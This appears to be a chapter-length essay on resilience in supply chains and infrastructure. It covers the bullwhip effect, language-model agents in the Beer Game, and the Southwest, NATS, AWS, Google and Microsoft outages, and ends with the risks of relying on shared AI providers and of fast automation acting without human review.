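If the planner prices every missing box at $20, the 101st to 120th boxes each save 20 × 10% = $2 a week and cost $1, so the software stocks them. The next 80 boxes each save 20 × 1% = $0.20, so it stops at 120. If the planner instead prices a box missing after an accident at $500, those 80 boxes each save 500 × 1% = $5, and the best stock is 200 boxes.

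Leaving out the severe shortage therefore cuts the stock by 40%. The leaner depot is $80 a week cheaper to run and looks like the better choice in 99 weeks out of 100. Over 100 weeks it saves $8,000 in storage but loses, on average, $40,000 to a severe shortage in one of those weeks. The planner can avoid this without an exact price for the severe shortage, because any price above $100 a box justifies the larger stock.

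A correct price does not help if the estimated probability is wrong. Assuming that accidents are independent, two years of weekly records have about a 35% chance of containing no major accident. Software that estimates demand from records with no major accident would stop at 120 boxes again, whatever the price.

Large stocks are a poor choice for goods that spoil quickly or that customers can easily replace. If a shortage would do serious harm, the planner can either put a price on the shortage or set a minimum stock that the software may not cut.

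### The bullwhip effect

Firms in a supply chain also disturb one another. Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that customers bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, but shops' orders fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more. They called this increase in fluctuations up the chain the bullwhip effect, as Chen, Drezner and colleagues recount in *The Bullwhip Effect*.

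An ordinary forecasting rule is enough to cause it. Suppose a shop averages its sales over the last p periods and aims to have enough stock, on the shelf or on its way, to cover average sales for L periods, where L is the lead time between placing an order and receiving it. Each order replaces what the shop has just sold and adds any change in the target:

order = (1 + L/p) × latest sales − (L/p) × sales p periods earlier.

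Suppose a shop averages its last four weeks of sales to set its stock target and waits four weeks for deliveries. It normally sells 100 units a week, but one week it sells 120. The average rises to 105 and the stock target from 400 to 420, so the shop orders 140 units to replace what it sold and meet the new target. Four weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average, the target returns to 400, and the shop orders only 80. The supplier's orders have risen 40 units above normal and later fallen 20 below it, although customers bought only 20 extra units.

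In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) worked out how large the effect must be. They compared variances, a variance being the average squared distance from the mean, and obtained the lower bound

Var(orders) / Var(sales) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

With p = 4, the formula gives 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 for a lead time of L = 2, and 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 for L = 4. The shop above also has a ratio of 5, because its sales rose by 20 once while its orders went 40 above normal and then 20 below, and (40² + 20²) / 20² = 5.

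The bound assumes that sales in one period are independent of sales in the next, and that the shop can return surplus stock without charge. The second assumption is unrealistic, but it made little difference in simulations. A shop can reduce the swings by averaging sales over a longer period. With L = 4, raising p from 4 to 8 brings the bound back down to 2.5, but the shop then takes longer to notice a real change in demand.

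Longer chains are worse because each firm treats the orders it receives as demand. With L = 2 and p = 4 at each of three stages, the bound is 2.5³, or about 15.6. Chen and colleagues' formula gives a smaller figure, 8.5, if every firm can see the shop's actual sales, so sharing data reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Better forecasts would not remove every cause either, because firms also save up orders to place in large batches, stock up during price promotions, and ask for more than they need when they expect a supplier to ration a scarce product.

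A supplier facing these swings needs more spare stock or capacity to give the same service. But the shop has no reason to make its software smooth the orders, because the supplier pays for that extra stock or capacity. As with the drivers in Braess's paradox, each firm can minimise its own costs and leave the whole chain worse off.

### Language models in the Beer Game

Management schools teach the bullwhip effect with the Beer Game, a simulation from the 1960s. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. In each week of the game, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next player up the chain, and the factory decides how many to make. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and the players may not talk to each other. Each player pays $0.50 a week for every case in stock and $1 a week for every case owed to a customer. In the standard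 version, customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week after that. Human players often forget about beer already on its way, order too much when they run short, and end up with a glut.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave each of the four roles to an AI agent running on a language model. Their first article, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025), reported that advanced models had overcome the bullwhip effect. Their longer paper, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), is more cautious. It compares the agents with 11 teams of Georgia Tech students, leaving out a twelfth team whose costs were far higher than the rest. The table gives the average cost in dollars of a 20-week game, with and without a limit on what each agent could spend.

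| Players | No spending limit | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 708 |
| Student teams | 3,207 | – |

The older GPT-4o mini amplified the swings, and its costs were more than twice the students'. The newer models did better than the student average. The lowest cost, $652, was 80% below that average and came from the Qwen model when it had both a spending limit and live figures for customer demand. The paper calls this model Qwen-3 4B in the text and Qwen2.5 3B in the table of costs, so it is unclear which version produced the result.

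The 80% figure overstates the agents' advantage because a few disastrous teams raised the average student cost. The median team spent $1,735, and seven of the 11 teams beat GPT-5 mini when the model had no spending limit. The best Qwen result is 62% below the median but only slightly better than the best student team, which spent $695.50. All these models are well behind the best now available, so their costs are a poor guide to what current systems would achieve.

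Individual runs can also cost much more than a low average suggests. In a longer, 25-week game, GPT-5 mini cost $3,927 on average over 30 runs but $8,644 in the worst one. The Qwen model averaged $1,585, with a worst run of $2,847. Customer demand and the agents' instructions were identical in every run, but the results differed because a language model's output is partly random.

Long and colleagues found that these random differences grew up the chain. The Qwen retailer placed almost the same orders in every run, but the distributor's and factory's orders varied widely, and the spread grew over the weeks. An odd order from one player changes the next player's stock and backlog, which affect that player's orders. The researchers call this the agent bullwhip. It appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents were creating swings as well as passing them on.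 Newer models may damp the ordinary bullwhip effect, but even the most successful model in this experiment produced the agent bullwhip.

The researchers also analysed a simplified chain in which each player's stock target contains a random error with variance σ². An error by one player adds at least 2σ²Γᵐ to the variance of orders m steps further up, where

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ).

Here θ is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers, and λ is the weight the forecast gives to the latest order. If θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6, so the effect is about 18 times larger after three steps. The calculation allows negative orders, which the game does not, but it shows why a retailer's small errors can matter a great deal to a factory.

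The researchers tried using the model's most common answer out of 10 and then out of 100, but the orders varied about as much as before. They concluded that the model lacked a sound ordering policy, so repeated sampling produced the same mistakes, such as overreacting to a backlog.

Limiting each agent's spending worked better. In the 25-week game, it cut the Qwen model's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%. The limit was twice total customer demand, which the researchers knew in advance. A real firm would have to guess future demand, and a limit set too low would stop an agent from responding to a genuine surge.

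Training was even more effective. After one Qwen model learned from simulated games in all four roles, its average cost fell to $952 and its worst to $1,353. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. They attribute the difference to feedback from the whole chain. However, the successful version they report also scored each decision by the player's own later costs, so the benefit may have come mainly from one model learning all four roles.

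In a real supply chain, the firms would probably use different models. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) studies a Beer Game that mixes agents that reason at a basic level with agents that try to anticipate how their orders will affect the rest of the chain. It treats the bullwhip effect as a product of friction between the two. Results also depend on how engineers set up the agents. In an informal run described in *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, agents managed by Claude Opus 4.8 ran up costs 2.6 times those of human teams, and the factory at one point ordered ten times real demand. One run is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a stronger model will always do better.

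The game itself does not model severe shortages realistically. Each missing case costs $1 a week, whether the retailer is short one case or 500. Customer demand varied in the training games, but no factory or port closed. An agent that plays the game perfectly could still stock far too little of a product such as a hospital drug.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Airlines need spare crews and spare time in their schedules as well as spare equipment. Many large airlines route passengers through a few hubs, so aircraft and crews keep returning to the same airports. Southwest Airlines runs a point-to-point network, flying directly between pairs of cities. This saves passengers a connection, but aircraft and crews can end up scattered across the country when flights stop.

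Southwest cancelled some flights ahead of Winter Storm Elliott, but the weather was worse than forecast. The airline cancelled almost every flight at Denver, its largest station, from the evening of 21 December, and at Chicago Midway, its second largest, from midday on 22 December. It restarted operations at Denver on the morning of 23 December and at Midway at the end of that day. A quarter of its flight crews were based at the two airports, its chief operating officer told the Senate (Watterson, 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*).

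Southwest crews usually work three-day assignments that take them across the network. A crew that could not leave Denver on the first day also missed its flights on the second and third days, in cities where the weather might be fine. Schedulers could fill some of these gaps with reserve crews from other bases. But as the storm moved east, more airports cancelled flights shortly before departure, and schedulers had to discard plans they had just made.

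The airline relied on two separate programs to recover, according to *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Murray, 2023), testimony to the same hearing from the president of the pilots' union. Baker rearranged aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews, which SkySolver assigned. The two could produce conflicting plans, for example by sending an aircraft to a city where nobody was available to fly it.

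Both programs were conventional optimisation software, and the failure involved no learned model or AI agent. Watterson testified that the crew software never stopped working. Changes arrived faster than staff could enter them, so the software no longer had accurate crew assignments. In a hypothetical case where 300 changes arrive every hour and staff can enter 200, the backlog after ten hours is 1,000, and staff will not enter a newly reported change for another five hours. By then the crew may have moved, run out of legal working hours or gone to a hotel, so a plan that is optimal for the recorded assignments can still be useless.

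By 24 December, crew schedulers had told dispatchers they could not handle any more inquiries. Staff had to track crews by hand, and crews waited on hold for hours when they phoned to report where they were and ask for instructions. KSL's *Southwest explains its meltdown to Congress* describes a message sent to one cockpit to ask who was operating the flight. Some schedulers matched crews to aircraft with pencil and paper, but there were far too few of them to replace the software.

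Many pilots were available but in the wrong place. By the union's count, between 1,000 and 2,500 a day travelled as passengers instead of piloting, and Southwest flew 517 empty aircraft to get planes and crews back into position. On 26 December, the airline decided to cancel two thirds of its flights for the next three days, which reduced the number of new changes and gave staff time to find the crews. It returned to a normal schedule on 30 December.

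Between 21 December and 2 January, Southwest cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights, affecting over two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023). The order imposed a $140 million civil penalty, but only $35 million was payable in cash. Southwest received credits of $33 million for frequent-flyer points it had already given passengers and $72 million for issuing $90 million in vouchers for future delays and cancellations.

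The penalty was for poor customer service, late notices about flights, and late or improper refunds, not for the scheduling software or the lack of spare capacity. The department closed a separate investigation into whether Southwest had scheduled more flights than it could realistically operate, without reaching a finding, and the airline admitted no violation. In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) replaced the last $11 million cash payment with a credit for investment in the airline's operations centre, so Southwest paid $24 million in cash.

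### Was underinvestment the cause?

The pilots' union blames years of underinvestment. It had warned Southwest about its crew scheduling since 2014. Murray points to a similar failure in October 2021, when thunderstorms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations and cost the airline $75 million. In November 2022 the chief executive, Bob Jordan, conceded that the airline had outgrown its tools. Two weeks before the storm, Southwest announced $430 million in dividends. The union says other airlines also used SkySolver during the storm without trouble, which suggests that the problem was largely how Southwest connected and used its systems.

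Southwest disputed this. Jordan said that the storm had overwhelmed the technology but that the technology had not caused the crisis. Watterson blamed a broader lack of winter resilience, including too little de-icing equipment and extreme cold that affected the hydraulics of the boarding bridges. The airline also argued that its competitors' software had the same gap, according to a reporter's question in Insider Monkey's *Southwest Airlines Co. (NYSE:LUV) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. Both sides had a stake in the explanation, since management had approved the budgets and the union wanted more say in how the airline ran its operations.

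The stronger criticism of Southwest's technology spending is that too little of it went to recovering from mass cancellations. Airline Weekly's *Southwest Airlines Bulks Up Winter Weather Prep to Prevent Another Holiday Meltdown* reports that the airline spent roughly $1 billion on technology in 2019. Southwest had also begun a five-year modernisation plan in 2022. Yet Watterson acknowledged that the crew software could not work through a large backlog of broken assignments. Airline Weekly reported that Southwest scheduled an upgrade to be finished on 10 February 2023, about six weeks after the collapse. If the airline could close part of the gap that quickly, it could probably have done so after the 2021 failure.

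Underinvestment in recovery is therefore a good explanation for why the disruption lasted so long, but not for why it began. Better crew software would not have solved the de-icing problems in Denver. It would also have been of little use without current information about the crews, and getting that information required more schedulers and better ways for crews to report their positions.

Ordinary performance figures gave managers little reason to pay for any of this. Southwest completed 99.1% of its flights in the fourth quarter before the storm, its best figure in several years. Like the hospital depot with 120 boxes, the airline looked efficient until the rare event happened. The union put the cost of the collapse at $820 million. The airline later spent $112.4 million on its operations centre, including software to help aircraft and crews recover. If that investment would prevent such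 a collapse, it would pay for itself as long as the chance of one during its working life was above about 14%. The threshold would be higher if the investment only made a collapse less severe.

Southwest ranked third of the ten largest US airlines for both punctuality and completed flights in the first nine months of 2025, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. The U.S. Department of Transportation attributes the improvement to the airline's investments. But these rankings mostly reflect ordinary days, so they are weak evidence of how well Southwest would recover if another storm closed two of its main crew bases at once.

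## How one fault spreads through connected systems

Southwest's flights stopped first at Denver and Chicago, and cancellations then reached cities with clear skies because crews were due there next. This was a cascade, a failure that spreads from one part to others that depend on it. In a common-mode failure, several parts fail together because they share a weakness, as two lamps go out when the socket they share fails. Spare capacity and barriers can stop a cascade, but they do little to protect parts that all have the same flaw.

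A shared weakness can make a backup almost useless. Suppose a main system and its backup each fail one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail at once one time in a million. Reliability engineers write β for the share of failures that have a common cause, so the chance of losing both systems is roughly β × p, where p is the chance of losing one. If β is 10%, that chance is one in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate for independent failures. For an error in software that both systems run, β is close to 100%.

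### Perrow's argument and the reply

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. These systems have complex interactions, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They also have tight coupling, meaning that there is so little time or spare capacity between parts that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can act. Perrow started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where several failures combined in a way nobody had anticipated.

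In a complex network, some combinations of faults will come as a surprise. A network of 50 systems contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, far more than engineers can test. If the systems are tightly coupled, the accident is over before staff understand it, whereas loose coupling gives them time to work out what has happened and improvise.

Extra safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Staff may also relax because they expect the devices to catch their mistakes, and managers may use the added safety margin to run the system faster. Perrow recommended radically redesigning systems where an accident could be catastrophic or, failing that, giving up the technology.

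Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, instead studied organisations that had avoided disaster despite these conditions: the FAA's air traffic control system, the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. According to later researchers, staff at such organisations treat small errors as signs of a larger weakness, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely and prepare to recover from mistakes. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem decides what to do, whatever their rank.

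Both camps accept that complexity and tight coupling can cause accidents, but they disagree about whether good organisation can keep preventing them. Safety records alone cannot settle this. If accidents happen at random, then at the usual 95% confidence level, 30 years without one is still compatible with a true rate of one per decade. Perrow's prediction also sets no date by which an accident must happen, so no accident-free period can refute it. Detailed accounts of single failures are more useful because they show whether anyone could have stopped the failure from spreading.

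### One flight plan, 28 August 2023

At 08:32 on a busy public holiday, software at the UK air traffic control company NATS received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Both the main system and its backup shut down within about 20 seconds, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The software followed hand-written rules and contained no AI.

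The system was designed to find the part of each route that lay in UK airspace and pass the details to controllers' screens. A flight plan describes a route partly as a list of waypoints, which are named positions on the map. Before NATS received this plan, Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow across Europe, had added extra waypoints, as it routinely does.

The software found where the flight would enter UK airspace, then searched for the exit. It rejected two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in northern France, whose code is DVL. The original plan also contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain. Because the codes matched, the software placed the exit from UK airspace at Devil's Lake, well before the entry.

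The airline had done nothing wrong. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another waypoint, and the software had already processed over 15 million flight plans. The error could occur only if two waypoints with the same code lay on either side of UK airspace, one of them was close to the exit point, and both that waypoint and the exit point were missing from the original plan. The same flight had operated on other days, but never on a track that met all these conditions.

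The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. When it took over, it received the same flight plan and stopped for the same reason, a common-mode failure. The backup protected NATS against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program.

### Four hours of stored data

Controllers still had their information at first, because their own system holds flight data for the next four hours. But they had less than four hours to work with, because aircraft change speed, height and route, and someone has to enter each change. NATS had seven terminals for typing in data by hand, which could process about 60 plans an hour instead of the usual 700 to 800. NATS told the reviewers that after about two hours, changes pile up faster than staff can enter them, however much data is stored.

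NATS therefore limited traffic from 11:00, an hour and a half before the stored data ran out. It first allowed 360 flights an hour across UK airspace, and had cut the limit to 30 by early afternoon.

Engineers took much longer than two hours to restart the processing software. A separate messaging system kept each flight plan at the front of its queue until the software confirmed receipt. The software never confirmed the faulty plan, so whenever engineers reconnected the two systems, the messaging system resent the plan and the software stopped again, as each was designed to do.

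NATS's engineers understood each system better than they understood the connection between them. The on-call specialist tried to fix the fault remotely, then needed an hour and a half to reach the site. It took more than three hours for anyone to contact a design expert and more than four to contact the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft. The supplier estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, nearly six hours after it had stopped, and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

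By then the failure had spread to the airlines. Aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, replacement flights filled up quickly, and some passengers did not get home until the following weekend. The review estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours and at least another 300,000 had shorter delays. The review based these figures on airport statistics because the airlines declined to share their passenger lists. The total cost was probably between £75 million and £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million.

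### Why a safe stop caused so much disruption

Programmers had designed the software to stop whenever it produced an impossible result. Controllers rely partly on the data on their screens to keep aircraft apart, so a missing flight plan is safer than a wrong one. The choice worked in that respect, since NATS reported no safety incidents as a direct result of the failure.

But passengers kept arriving at airports after the software stopped. The shutdown was also a very broad response, because it shut out about 800 flight plans an hour over a single bad one. NATS defended it by saying that the program could not detect whether the problem affected one plan or many. The supplier added that a plan set aside might be lost, and that later messages amending it would then make no sense.

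Despite those difficulties, the reviewers concluded that the system should have isolated the bad plan. Tests in June 2024 showed that the software version NATS introduced in 2018 had a check that would have sent the plan to a person and carried on with the rest. The supplier dropped that check when it rewrote the program in 2021, and NATS did not know the check had ever existed. A safer design could set aside one bad plan, along with any later messages about the same flight, and stop completely only if several plans failed in quick succession.

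The reviewers also asked whether NATS could hire enough people to take over the software's work by hand. NATS replied that doing 80% of it would take about 200 more staff and £10.75 million a year, and that so much typing would introduce more errors. Based on the review's cost estimate, the extra staff would save more than they cost only if they prevented a failure this expensive at least once every seven to nine years. NATS had little financial reason to pay for them, because its own penalty was about £1.8 million.

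The failure fits Perrow's description of such accidents better than his conclusion that they are inevitable. Several unrelated conditions had to combine, the backup gave no protection, and NATS said that constant upgrades made it "effectively impossible" to keep an up-to-date map of its systems. The reviewers thought NATS was wrong to class this as a minor finding. Yet people had several chances to prevent or shorten the outage. NATS's specification had required the software to cope with duplicate waypoints, but the programmers missed that requirement. The engineers' escalation procedure brought in the people with the most relevant knowledge last, the opposite of what the high-reliability researchers recommend.

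Controllers kept aircraft safely apart all day, which is the kind of reliability the Berkeley group studied. An organisation can be excellent at avoiding collisions but much worse at keeping its service running.

### Two programs and an address book, 20 October 2025

Many airlines and banks run some of their software on computers rented from a cloud provider. DynamoDB, a database service from the largest provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), failed in northern Virginia at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 (7:48 the next morning in London). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to a conflict between two automated processes. Like the NATS failure, it came from conventional automation, not AI.

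The processes maintained records in the domain name system (DNS), which converts a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines. One program regularly wrote a new plan of which addresses to use. Three independent copies of another program, the enactor, applied these plans, so that the work would continue if one copy failed.

That night one enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main record, a faster enactor had installed a much newer plan. The slow enactor overwrote that plan with its old one. The faster enactor was then deleting outdated plans, including the one that had just come back into use. This removed every address for the service and left the records in a state that no enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

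The case supports Perrow's warning about safety devices, since a single enactor could not have conflicted with itself. AWS still had reason to run more than one, because the service would otherwise have depended on a single copy. The weakness was the gap between checking a plan and applying it, and a check at the moment of applying it would probably have prevented the conflict.

### How overload outlasts its cause

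Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 am, after two hours and 37 minutes. The disruption lasted more than 14 hours, as other services that depended on DynamoDB failed or struggled to recover. The table gives Pacific times from AWS's account.

| Problem | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB has no address | 11:48 pm | 2:25 am |
| Manager of physical servers cannot catch up | 2:25 am | 5:28 am |
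| Limits on requests for new servers | 4:14 am | 1:50 pm |
| New servers wait for network settings | 5:28 am | 10:36 am |
| Traffic software removes healthy servers | 5:30 am | 9:36 am |

Customers could keep running their existing servers but could not start new ones. A program that manages AWS's physical machines must renew its claim, or lease, on each machine every few minutes through the DynamoDB database. Leases expired during the outage, and once DynamoDB was back, the program tried to renew a huge number of them at once. Attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue, making it longer. AWS calls this congestive collapse.

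Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. If it fails for one minute, it leaves 4,800 callers waiting. If each caller asks only once, the spare capacity of 20 requests a second clears the backlog in four minutes, but repeated requests use up that capacity and can keep the service overloaded.

Now suppose callers give up after ten seconds and ask again. The 4,800 waiting callers send 480 requests a second, on top of the 80 new ones. The queue soon takes longer than ten seconds to get through, so the service spends all its time answering requests that callers have already given up on, even though the original fault has gone. Computer scientists call this a metastable failure. To end it, an operator has to empty the queue and turn away any request that the service cannot answer in time.

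AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this situation and tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted the management machines, which emptied the queues. New servers then started without network settings because another program was working through its own backlog. As a result, health checks failed on working servers, and the software that spreads traffic across servers kept removing them and putting them back. The extra work overloaded the checking system and triggered an automatic safeguard that took more capacity out of service. Engineers fixed this by switching off the safeguard.

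In September 2015, a brief network disruption had similarly left one of DynamoDB's internal services overloaded, and sites including Netflix and Airbnb had trouble for six to eight hours, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Details DynamoDB Outage, Preventive Measures* (2015). AWS had therefore known for a decade that a short fault could set off a long overload. Repairing one service did not protect another that could fail in the same way, which is a difficulty for organisations that hope to become reliable by learning from past failures.

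AWS did not name any banks or transport companies in its account. At the time, customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax, the payment app Venmo and the ride-hailing company Lyft reported problems. United Airlines said the outage had affected its app, website and some internal systems. The outage affected flights much less than the NATS failure did, because air traffic control did not depend on the service.

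Nine days later, Microsoft's cloud, Azure, failed after a faulty configuration change that its safeguards should have blocked. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* (2025) lists Alaska Airlines, NatWest and Heathrow's website among those affected. As machines dropped out, traffic became unbalanced across the rest, and some regions without the original fault slowed down too. Microsoft restored the service gradually to avoid overloading it again.

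### London, 20 October 2026

Exactly a year after the AWS outage, a Google data centre in London lost power. It had two main electricity feeds, A and B, as well as diesel generators and batteries that could carry the load for about five minutes while the generators started. Staff had disconnected feed B for repairs. At 06:53 an underground cable outside the building failed and cut off feed A, and the generators never started.

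In its incident report, Google Cloud (2026) blamed the controllers that should have started the generators. Their sensors measured voltage on the supply side of the open switch on feed B, where electricity was present but could not reach the building, so the controllers registered a healthy supply. A standby controller ran the same logic and read the same sensors. When staff tried to switch the building to another supply remotely, the system blocked them because of the same false reading. By the time they switched it by other means, the batteries had run out.

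As at NATS, the backup had the same flaw as the main system, and the failure spread. Google divides its London region into three zones so that customers can move their work if one fails. Many did so within minutes, largely through automatic systems, and this used up the available capacity in the other two zones. Some services there also depended on components in the zone without power. Google put the total disruption at six hours and eight minutes, although the main supply had been out for little more than an hour.

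ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* (2026) reported that the banking app Revolut was among the worst affected, and that its customers could not pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours. Some Lloyds and HSBC customers could not log in. The parcel company DPD also had problems, and RTTNews' *Google Cloud Restores UK Services After Power Outage Disrupts Banks* (2026) reported that NHS England was affected too.

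The timing illustrates tight coupling, since staff had a few minutes to diagnose a fault that their instruments hid. Staff in the Netherlands had even less time that July. Google Cloud (2026) reported that a three-millisecond voltage drop there triggered a protective breaker, and three services were interrupted for nearly 15 hours.

Yet Google could have found the London flaw beforehand by cutting the live supply while the other feed was disconnected. It has since tested the generators under a full transfer of load, and staff now practise the emergency procedure twice a shift. High-reliability researchers would recommend both measures. They should prevent this failure from recurring, but not one that depends on a combination of conditions nobody has thought to test.

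### Microsoft, 12 November 2026

Microsoft's outage three weeks later spread mainly because its systems moved traffic away from failing machines. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, named three causes in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). A July update had left a defect in the gateway servers, through which users reach Outlook and other services. About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, a messaging and meeting service, onto the same gateway as email. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason.

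No single factor was enough to cause the outage. The update had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they mostly used older machines with fewer processor cores, where it was less severe. Losing 14% of capacity raises the load on each remaining server by about 16% (1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.16), and Teams traffic and the North American peak increased it further.

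Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) explains that when servers stopped responding, the traffic system sent their work to healthy ones. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and together receive 850. If one fails, the other nine handle 94 each and users notice nothing. If a second fails, the remaining eight receive 106 each, which is more than they can handle. The next failure raises that to 121. Once the remaining servers are overloaded, redirecting traffic spreads the failure. At the worst point in Microsoft's outage, more than 80% of the affected gateway servers had stopped responding.

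Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reported that a separate mechanism that should have contained the failure did not work. Engineers took about three hours to establish that they had too few working servers rather than a surge in traffic. They then had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply a fix, restart it again and return it to use, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Email and the services that depend on it were down for 23 hours and 50 minutes. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reported that in Britain some hospitals cancelled operations and some staff went back to paper records. Microsoft said the cause had nothing to do with AI.

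Microsoft now plans to divide the gateways into smaller zones, so that a failure in one cannot use up the capacity of all. However, a busy zone will no longer be able to borrow spare servers from a quiet one, so each will need its own reserve. An operator that judges its performance only by ordinary days will be tempted to merge the zones again.

### Relying on a few AI providers

The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites the Google and Microsoft outages as examples of how one provider's failure can affect many firms at once. It adds that growing use of AI increases firms' dependence on shared providers and creates new forms of it. Few firms train their own large language models. Most pay an AI company for access to one, and that company usually runs the model in a large data centre that it or a cloud provider owns. A bank that uses an AI agent may therefore depend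 on a cloud provider it did not choose, as well as on the AI company.

Two AI companies are a poor backup for each other if both rent computers from the same provider in the same region, because one fault can stop both. After the Google outage, Scott Dawson, who runs the payments company DECTA UK, made a similar point about ordinary software. He told ITPro that banks may not know whether their backup supplier uses the same infrastructure as their main one. Microsoft's outage affected both Anthropic and OpenAI, although a company can lose its email without losing its models.

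Separate infrastructure does not help much unless it has spare capacity. Suppose three AI providers each serve a third of the market and run at 75% of capacity. If one fails and its customers split evenly between the other two, demand on each will be 112.5% of its capacity. They would have to turn customers away or slow down for everyone, as happened in the zones next to Google's failed one. Programs that automatically repeat failed requests would add to the load. Because the chips that run large models are expensive, providers have a strong reason not to keep many idle.

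Switching AI providers also differs from switching data centres, because another company's model may respond differently to the same instructions, whereas a cloud backup usually runs the same program somewhere else. A bank would have to test its fraud checks or payment agent on the second model in advance and repeat the tests whenever either model changed. It could instead run the same model at a second site, which protects against a power cut but not against a flaw in the model. NATS faced a similar choice and told the reviewers that the main obstacle was the cost of developing and checking different backup software.

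An AI provider can also cause trouble without an outage. If it updates a model, thousands of firms may get different decisions on the same day, with no error message to alert them. Firms can limit this risk by staying on a fixed version until they have tested the new one, as long as the provider keeps the old one available. They have less protection when models from different companies make the same mistakes.

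Most financial firms currently give their AI agents limited freedom, which reduces the damage an outage can do. If an agent only recommends decisions, staff can usually carry on without it, though more slowly. But if an agent approves payments by itself, a failure at its provider delays every payment unless the bank has another system that can handle the full volume.

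## Automated actions that outrun human intervention

An outage stops software from acting, but software that keeps acting on a mistake can do more harm every second until someone notices, decides what to do and does it. A clerk who types one wrong order a minute makes 45 in 45 minutes. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital made more than four million trades in the same amount of time, or about 1,500 a second.

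If every mistaken action does about the same harm, then

total harm = actions per minute × harm per action × minutes until the system stops.

If a program works 1,000 times as fast as a clerk, its supervisor has to stop it 1,000 times as quickly to keep the damage the same. People cannot speed up that much, so operators have to limit what the program can do before anyone reacts.

### The chance of failure and the chance of harm

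Engineers put most of their effort into making failures rarer. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, argue that they should also work out how often a failure leads to harm. They write the expected loss, meaning the average loss per decision, as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, and P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level A, which ranges from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. The framework is Bayesian because an operator can start with rough estimates of these probabilities and update them as incidents accumulate.

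One example is a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month. Its software fails on 3% of them, and each failure that gets through costs $50,000 on average.

| | Almost no human review | Human review of larger loans |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a month | 30 | 30 |
| Share of failures that cause harm | 85% | 15% |
| Harmful failures a month | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected loss a month | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |
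| Extra cost of review | – | $100,000 |

Human review saves the lender $950,000 a month after accounting for its cost, although the software is no more accurate than before. The numbers are invented, and the saving depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers catch 85% of failures. People checking software that is right 97% of the time might catch far fewer.

An operator can estimate P(H | F, A) by testing. If harm follows whenever the system carries out a failed decision, and never otherwise, P(H | F, A) is the chance that such a decision is carried out. A bank could include 200 faulty payments in a test and count how many its staff and software fail to stop. If 30 go through, the estimate is 15%.

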